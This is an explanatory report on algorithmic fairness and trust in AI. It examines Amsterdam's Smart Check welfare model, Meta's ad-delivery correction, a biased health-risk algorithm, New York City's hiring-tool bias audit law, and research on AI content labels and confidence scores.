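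The false positive rate is the natural choice for someone who worries about innocent people, since it gives a blameless applicant's chance of being investigated. Amsterdam instead chose the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The two measures can give different results. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants were blameless, compared with 40% of the others. If the false positive share had been exactly 14% in both groups, the chance of a blameless applicant being flagged would have been 26% for Dutch applicants (14 / 53) and 35% for non-Dutch applicants (14 / 40).

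The city's measure does have a practical advantage. An office can calculate the false positive share by investigating the people it flags and counting its mistakes. To calculate the false positive rate, it also has to estimate how many of the people it didn't flag were blameless, which requires checking some of them.

By the city's measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. According to the Pulitzer Center, it also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

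The engineers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the opposite for cases that had not merited investigation. On the old applications, the gap between the two groups in wrong flags almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

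### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on real applications for about three months, and the correction did not hold. Lighthouse Reports found that the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often.

The model also failed at its main purpose, which was to reduce the number of investigations. It mostly increased that number, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to merit a closer look than those caseworkers flagged. That comparison is rough because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no applications from the same months that only people had screened.

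The extra investigations probably arose because the model was trained on cases that caseworkers had already picked out as suspicious. More than half of those cases merited investigation, whereas staff flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of blameless applicants. Among 1,000 past investigations, 500 of them of blameless people, it wrongly flags 50. Among 1,000 ordinary applicants, 930 of them blameless, it wrongly flags 93, and there are only 70 it could flag correctly. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold for flagging an application.

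The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the applicants may have changed. The engineers chose a correction that offset the bias they saw in applications from 2021 and 2022. If the migrants who applied in 2023 had fewer of the characteristics that raised earlier migrants' scores, that correction would have been too strong, and Dutch applicants would have received more than their share of the wrong flags.

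Chance may also have played a part, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If half came from women and half from men, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, it would have wrongly flagged about 22% more women than men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been more or less conclusive. For smaller groups, such as migrant mothers, a pilot of this size could have shown almost nothing.

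The count of wrong flags also depends on investigators' judgment, and the city admitted that labelling cases was partly subjective. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants, they would have recorded some wrong flags on migrants as correct. The records would then have overstated the share of wrong flags that fell on Dutch applicants.

The city had never tried to correct some of the unfairness, so neither a changed population nor bad luck is needed to explain it. Engineers adjusted the weights only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the reweighting widened that gap. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average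 and still discriminate against migrant women.

Lighthouse Reports could not see individual records because European privacy law protects them, so it sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

### What the city and the claimants concluded

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed enormous bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

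Some of the people who built Smart Check thought the city ended the pilot too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam promised a study of human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said "Niente, zero, nada" to using AI to assess applicants.

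The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, had opposed the project long before the pilot. Its objections persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop. It argued that the model interfered with people's fundamental rights, and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm.

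Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, was not surprised by the result and agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the suspicion claimants face and benefits that lag behind the cost of living. They objected to any system that made suspicion more efficient, so even perfectly equal false positive rates would not have resolved their objection.

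The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than staff do. Both claims date from before the pilot, and anyone who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the correction worked.

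### Evening out who sees housing ads

Meta's correction has a longer record in live use. In 2022 the US government accused the company of discriminating in how it showed housing ads on Facebook, partly by letting its algorithms use characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled the case, paid a penalty of $115,054 and built the correction, called the Variance Reduction System.

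The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group, it takes the group's share of this ad's impressions, or views, and its share of all the ads that the advertiser's target audience has recently seen. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × sum of |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each get 50% of the views but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. While the ad runs, the system keeps measuring the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids in the auctions that decide which ad each user sees.

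The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a variance of 10%, and tighter ones for 5%. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks the results. These figures, for the 10% limit and ads with more than 1,000 views, come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Variance by | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target, mid-2024 | Result |
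|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Estimated race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Meta, 2023) presented the first of these results as a step towards a fairer ad system. Meta beat every target in both periods, even though the targets had risen. However, Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, and it had no ads running without the system for comparison. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas, then adds random noise to protect privacy. The noise probably doesn't make Meta's results look better than they are, because in Guidehouse's test on artificial data, 54.2% of ads met the 5% limit without noise and only 32.9% met it with noise.

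Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and college courses, and labelled only one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% for every unlabelled ad and below 10% for every labelled one. The system made less difference in the 18 pairs that tested sex, because 15 of the unlabelled ads already had a variance below 5%.

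Imana and colleagues had to estimate the expected shares from the average audience of the labelled ads, which partly assumes that the system works. The main result is still convincing because the change in who saw the ads was so large. The hair care ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black without the label and 43% to 44% Black with it.

The labelled ads were fairer, but on average they reached 9.8% fewer people for the same budget and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair care ad, both groups saw less of it. Researchers call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses and nobody gains. The two ads in each pair went to separate audiences so they wouldn't compete with each other, and differences between those audiences may explain some of the extra cost.

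Fairness corrections can avoid levelling down. When Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Landlords couldn't copy this, because the settlement stops Meta from letting housing advertisers target ads by race or sex, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes.

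The settlement's measure also leaves gaps that Meta could exploit, although Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta has done so. It measures views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives every ad equal weight, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most views uncorrected.

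Meta also applies the system to job and credit ads, where it has no legal target to meet. When the hair care ad was labeled as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55% to 60% Black, much closer to the uncorrected figure. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the legal target matters as much as the technology. The U.S. Department of Justice said that court oversight of the housing system would run until 27 June 2026.

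Meta's correction may have lasted longer than Amsterdam's partly because Meta's system keeps adjusting each ad according to who has seen it so far, which lets it respond when the audience changes. Smart Check's weights were fixed before the pilot. Meta can make these adjustments because it knows immediately who has seen an ad, whereas a welfare office learns that a flag was wrong only after an investigation, when the applicant has already been harmed. Meta's figures show that the ads reached a more balanced audience, but not whether anyone found a home as a result.

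### Predicting illness instead of cost

Changing what a model predicts can remove a cause of unfairness that reweighting would only offset. The best-known example involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients at any given risk score.

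The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and Black patients, who have less access to care, had lower costs than equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one had $10,000 in medical bills last year and the other, who struggles to get appointments, had $6,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will still rank the second patient as less in need. Checking the algorithm's accuracy by race would not reveal this problem, because its cost predictions were equally good for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*.

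Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, and HealthExec reported that this reduced the bias by 84%. Hospitals can use records of chronic illness in place of bills, but Amsterdam had no equivalent remedy because its only evidence that an application merited investigation was its own staff's judgment.

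The 46.5% is a projection of whom the programme would select, and the 84% compares scores from two versions of the model. Neither measures what happened to patients after a health system switched to a corrected algorithm. Results in practice may differ because doctors may overrule a score and patients may turn down the help. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the original finding concerned one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the gain could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

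*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out that these programmes have limited capacity, so a fairer ranking mostly changes who gets in. That should still reduce harm if the new patients are sicker than the ones they replace. A health system could test this by moving its hospitals to the new target one at a time, in random order, and comparing enrolment, emergency admissions and deaths among Black and white patients who were equally ill at the start.

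## Do mandatory bias audits reduce discrimination in hiring?

New York City's bias audit law has made some useful figures about hiring software public, but they don't show whether the law has reduced discrimination. A bias audit checks whether a system's outputs differ between groups such as sexes or ethnicities. Unlike a fairness correction, it doesn't change the system, so it can reduce discrimination only if someone acts on the result, for example if an employer drops a biased tool or an applicant sues.

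### What New York City requires

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or employees up for promotion, but only if the employer relies heavily on the output. Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), that means the employer considers nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight would generally be outside the law.

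Employers may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but doesn't need the city's approval. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a general notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

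The law sets no pass mark for audits. Employers don't have to act on a poor result, although other laws against discrimination still apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The hope was that publicity, the risk of federal enforcement and applicants' choices would push employers towards fairer tools.

### How the impact ratio works

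The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75 (0.30 / 0.40). For tools that give scores without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The combinations can reveal discrimination that separate ratios for sex and race would miss.

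Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. The 0.75 in the example is below that threshold. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace civil rights law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't establish whether illegal discrimination occurred.

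Local Law 144 doesn't use the four-fifths rule. A sample audit in the department's rule has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women on a test of "culture fit". An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the test without breaking Local Law 144. When a group is small, one person's score can also change the ratio a lot. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, of whom three scored above the median, and a fourth would have raised the ratio to 0.44. The city has set no standard for statistical significance.

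### What the ratio misses

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues that the question for any screening method is whether it measures what the job requires. The impact ratio does not measure this. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have an impact ratio close to 1, but would be useless for finding good employees.

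The audit also leaves out people who never applied. Suppose an employer's software searches a database with equal numbers of qualified men and women, and invites 1,000 men and 200 women to apply. All of them apply, and a second tool selects 40% of each group. An audit of the second tool would show a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, although 400 men and only 80 women go forward. The city's law doesn't cover the first tool, because the people in the database hadn't yet applied for a job.

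When a tool scores candidates, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the women's rate divided by the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 are men and six are women, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43.

Averages across different jobs can hide discrimination too. In this invented example, a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and white applicants for finance jobs:

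| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (white) |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (Black) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a Stanford study, found roughly this pattern in 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all processed by a single vendor's software. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their group. If it had advanced them at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward. These are 1% of all applications, but the losses were concentrated among particular groups applying for particular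 jobs.

New York's rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers and different types of jobs. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they examined.

### Who publishes an audit?

Few employers publish bias audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for both as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students investigated 391 employers in late 2023. After checking the findings and contacting employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices, with only 11 employers publishing both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

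The 95% of employers for which the researchers found no audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. They may not use hiring software, or may have decided that a person's judgment counts for more than the software's score. Two companies could use the same product, but only one of them might need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

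The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent by email. But an applicant is unlikely to find more by searching than a trained student with half an hour. Some students clicked through nearly 20 pages without finding anything.

Employers with bad results have a good reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), although the law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

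### What the published audits contain

Published audits look better or worse depending on whether one counts individual ratios or whole audits. In *Null Compliance*, nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger set of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Both findings can be true because an audit in the city's format can contain 23 ratios, and a single low one is enough to count it towards the 53%. Some low ratios will also arise by chance because there are so many small groups.

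Missing data makes even the good results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the calculations leave these people out. For instance, the city's example of a résumé-screening audit gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84 but excludes 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would be 0.51.

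That is an extreme assumption. Gerchick and colleagues made similar worst-case calculations for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. The true ratios may well be better than either calculation suggests, but the audits don't include enough information to tell.

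About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law permits when an employer has too few records. Some of this data was nearly useless for measuring how a tool treats real people. For example, one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Gerchick and colleagues nevertheless found vendors and employers making broad claims based on such audits, including one vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases".

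### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations when they reviewed the same companies.

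These possible violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and where the employer had posted the results. The Comptroller did not establish that 17 companies had broken the law. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review couldn't measure how many others had failed to publish a required one.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, a weak method because applicants may not know that software has assessed them. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so benefits if employers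 expect tougher enforcement.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, closer reviews of published audits and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process to find violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the 17 possible violations. These refusals matter more than the promises because an employer that publishes nothing could still go unnoticed unless an applicant complains.

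The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gained more capacity in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget and staff, a new analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page tells people which failures they can report and links to an online form. None of this yet shows that more employers are complying with Local Law 144.

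### Has anyone measured who gets hired?

Neither of the two studies of published audits compared hiring before and after the law. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor, because they don't know which employers use covered tools.

Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits from 2023 with those from 2024, but found a second-year report for only 13 of 25 first-year reports. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and many didn't say whether the tool had changed. A better ratio in the second year could therefore mean a fairer tool, a different set of applicants or a different choice of data.

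Audits of a tool also don't cover the final hiring decision. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) instead follows candidates through several stages of a public employment agency's recruitment process. Researchers can use such records to see whether a gap appears before screening, when software screens applicants, or when a manager interviews them.

The law may also have effects that no audit would record. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. Whether its New York applicants are better off depends on how fairly its staff choose, and staff can be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. No law requires employers to publish the biases of human recruiters.

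A better test would compare whom employers in New York City hired with whom similar employers elsewhere hired, before and after July 2023. It should include every employer, whether or not it published an audit, so researchers wouldn't need to know which ones the law covered. But if few employers changed anything, the effect might be too small to detect.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect hiring, but only for the city's own workforce. It sets no deadline for the study.

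### Making the effect illegal

Newer state laws rely less on published audits. According to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), since January 2026 Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also can't use postcodes as a stand-in for such groups. They must tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, but in June 2026 the state postponed its detailed rules for these notices.

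Employers face legal consequences for discriminatory results under Illinois's law but not under Local Law 144. This difference matters less in practice because New York employers are also subject to general discrimination law. Without public audits, rejected applicants in Illinois may struggle to learn that a tool has treated their group worse.

Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose what a tool is for, what data it analyses and where that data comes from. It doesn't require an audit, but courts may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias in discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to test their tools without forcing them to publish figures that could be used against them. Employers could test more honestly than they do under New York's approach, or they could commission tests mainly for their lawyers.

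State law may matter more as federal enforcement weakens. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices with discriminatory effects, which gives a low impact ratio much of its legal force. Private lawsuits continue, however. Dunham reports that a federal judge has ruled that the software company Workday can be treated as an employer under anti-discrimination law, in a case brought by Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker who says he was turned down for more than 100 positions. Local Law 144 places duties only on employers and employment agencies, although vendors usually hold the data and are the ones who can change the model.

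## Do labels, disclosures and confidence scores make trust more accurate?

Labels that identify AI-made content tend to make people doubt it whether or not it is true, so they do little to help people tell true content from false. Accuracy ratings for AI products worked better in a simulated market, where they led people to avoid bad systems. Labels and ratings, like New York's bias audits, do not change the AI system and rely on people to use the information well.

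### When does more trust help?

Trust is roughly a person's belief that a system will help them when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose, while trustworthiness is how well the system can actually help. A company could raise trust by giving a chatbot a warmer tone without making its answers more reliable. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have no single definition of appropriate trust, but often describe it as a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it actually performs.

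| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the answer | Good decision | Overreliance |
| Person rejects the answer | Underreliance | Mistake avoided |

More trust leads people to accept more of a system's answers, which helps when the answers are right and does harm when they are wrong. Suppose someone accepts 70% of a system's answers, whether right or wrong, and a warmer tone raises this to 90%. If 80 of 100 answers are right, the person accepts 16 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. If only 30 are right, they accept 6 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones.

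To measure calibrated trust, researchers can compare people's ratings of a system with its reliability, or watch what people do when it disagrees with them. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, did both. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers looked at the cases in which the AI had disagreed with the person's first answer:

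overreliance = share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to

underreliance = share of the AI's right answers that people did not switch to

Doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. Only 20 doctors took part, and the study did not assign trust levels at random, so some of these differences may come from the doctors rather than from their trust.

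### Do labels help people judge what is true?

A label on an AI-made image shows how the image was made, but not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether people distinguish between the two. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU a series of news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. One group saw no labels, and the others saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of labelled images.

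| Image | Claim | Belief in the claim when labels were in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Fell | Improved |
| AI-made | True | Fell | Worsened |
| Human-made | False | Rose | Worsened |
| Human-made | True | No clear change | No clear change |

Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The benefit was also modest, with people correctly rejecting false claims with AI-made images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.

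The researchers also calculated sensitivity, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones scores about 0.5. If a warning lowers those figures to 50% and 31%, they still score about 0.5, because they believe fewer false claims only by being more sceptical of all claims.

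Sensitivity was 0.41 among people who saw labels and 0.47 among those who did not. The drop is small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so labels may not have worsened people's judgment, but nothing suggests they improved it. In focus groups before the experiment, people had expected labels to help them avoid deception.

One weakness is that the team found too few true posts with AI-made images, so it rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. People may react differently to true posts in an ordinary feed.

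*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey experiment on text. A representative sample of 3,861 British adults read the same article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half of them also saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. This label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it or their general worries about misinformation.

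The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. About half of the respondents in the mid-2024 survey had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the penalty may have shrunk as people became familiar with it. Other experiments on text have had mixed results. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe one in which labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article, and another in which labels did not significantly change perceived accuracy or people's intention to share.

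### Do labels stop people sharing?

People may doubt a post and still share it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research that compared labels about how a post was made with warnings that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a plain AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. The warnings, alone or combined with an AI label, were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Using such warnings makes sense if the aim is to stop deception, but someone first has to judge that the post is misleading, which is much harder to automate than detecting AI.

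There is less evidence from working platforms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of misinformation warnings on Twitter, which found that the warnings did not change overall interaction with posts, although well-explained ones could reduce it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent studies of AI labels found lower engagement. Lower engagement is a benefit only if it mainly affects deceptive posts, and labelling every AI-made image is a poor way to single those out.

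### How much AI-made content carries a label?

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They searched for posts on risky subjects, such as war, floods and politicians, and for posts about AI, then examined 500 of them by hand. Among the posts on risky subjects they found 43 deepfakes, fabricated or altered images or videos that viewers could mistake for real ones. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the full sample had a median of 160,000 views.

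The researchers also uploaded realistic images and videos from ten popular AI tools. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), even though 15 of the 17 original files contained hidden signals that free software could detect. Some labels are easy to miss. On Instagram, 40% of the labels in the wider sample appeared only in the post's description, which takes at least one extra click to open.

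Low coverage makes the small benefit of labels smaller still. If a label improves people's judgment of a false AI-made post by 2.8 percentage points, as in the experiment on images, and a third of such posts carry one, the average improvement is about 0.9 points:

0.33 × 2.8 = 0.9

This is a rough combination of two very different studies, and it leaves out any extra belief people may give to unlabeled posts. The audit counted labels but did not test how viewers interpreted them. It also covered a small, deliberately risky selection of posts, so 33% is not each platform's overall rate. Label coverage seems to have improved since earlier audits, and the platforms now add more of the labels themselves.

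Many platforms rely partly on creators to disclose their use of AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 18 social media platforms with rules on disclosure or labelling. Some of these rules exempt unrealistic content and minor edits. The EU's AI Act has required professional users to disclose deepfakes since August 2026, but it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, including many who post on social media.

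American political campaigns show that disclosure can achieve little when creators benefit from not disclosing their use of AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 ads made wholly or partly with AI by early September 2026 (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026) and 220 by mid-October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70% of the AI campaign videos contained no disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Fortune, 2026), which would be more than 150 of the 220.

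The true share of AI-made ads without a disclosure could be higher, because a disclosure makes an ad easy to find, while a convincing ad without one may be missed. In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that state laws had not solved the problem. Not every missing disclosure causes harm, because viewers don't need a label on an ad they can see is fake. Goldin notes that some of the ads were more obviously fake than others.

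### Why people keep quiet about using AI

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that people trust others less after they disclose using AI. Similarly, in an earlier experiment described by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants felt more negatively towards creators when they believed AI had been involved.

The penalty gives people a reason to say nothing. Suppose a freelance writer would lose 10 points of a client's trust by admitting to using AI, and 30 points if the client discovered it later. If the chance of discovery is 20%, staying silent costs an average of only six points:

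0.20 × 30 = 6

Writers can expect to do better by not disclosing unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. Those who disclose are probably more scrupulous, so the penalty falls on them rather than on the writers with the most to hide. Clients may also trust undisclosed work too much, as viewers did with false claims beside unlabelled images.

Better detection would weaken this incentive. The AI Act requires AI tools to add machine-readable marks to what they produce, so that platforms don't have to depend on creators' honesty. But Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms removed most of these marks during upload, which makes the content harder to identify if someone reposts it elsewhere.

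Creators could also reduce the penalty by explaining why they used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research in which people responded better to AI-made news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Even so, they trusted the publisher less than when it used photographs.

### Do confidence scores and expressions of doubt reduce overreliance?

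A label applies to a whole post, but people can use confidence scores to decide which of an AI's answers to doubt. The scores are accurate if, for example, the AI is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. When the medical students described earlier saw these percentages, they did somewhat better on questions the AI got wrong, though written explanations undid most of that benefit.

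Accurate scores don't prevent overreliance by themselves. Even with these scores, doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. Every participant saw a score, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong diagnoses the doctors would have accepted without one.

People may also struggle to use the scores in the cases that matter most. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. In another study it cites, endoscopists, who examine the body with a camera, weighed an AI's advice sensibly. Training and the type of task may explain the difference.

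An AI can also express doubt in words. Srinivasan and Thomason tested messages that recommended one diagnosis but gave a reason why another might be correct. When they showed these messages only when a person's trust was above 8 out of 10, overreliance at those times fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance.

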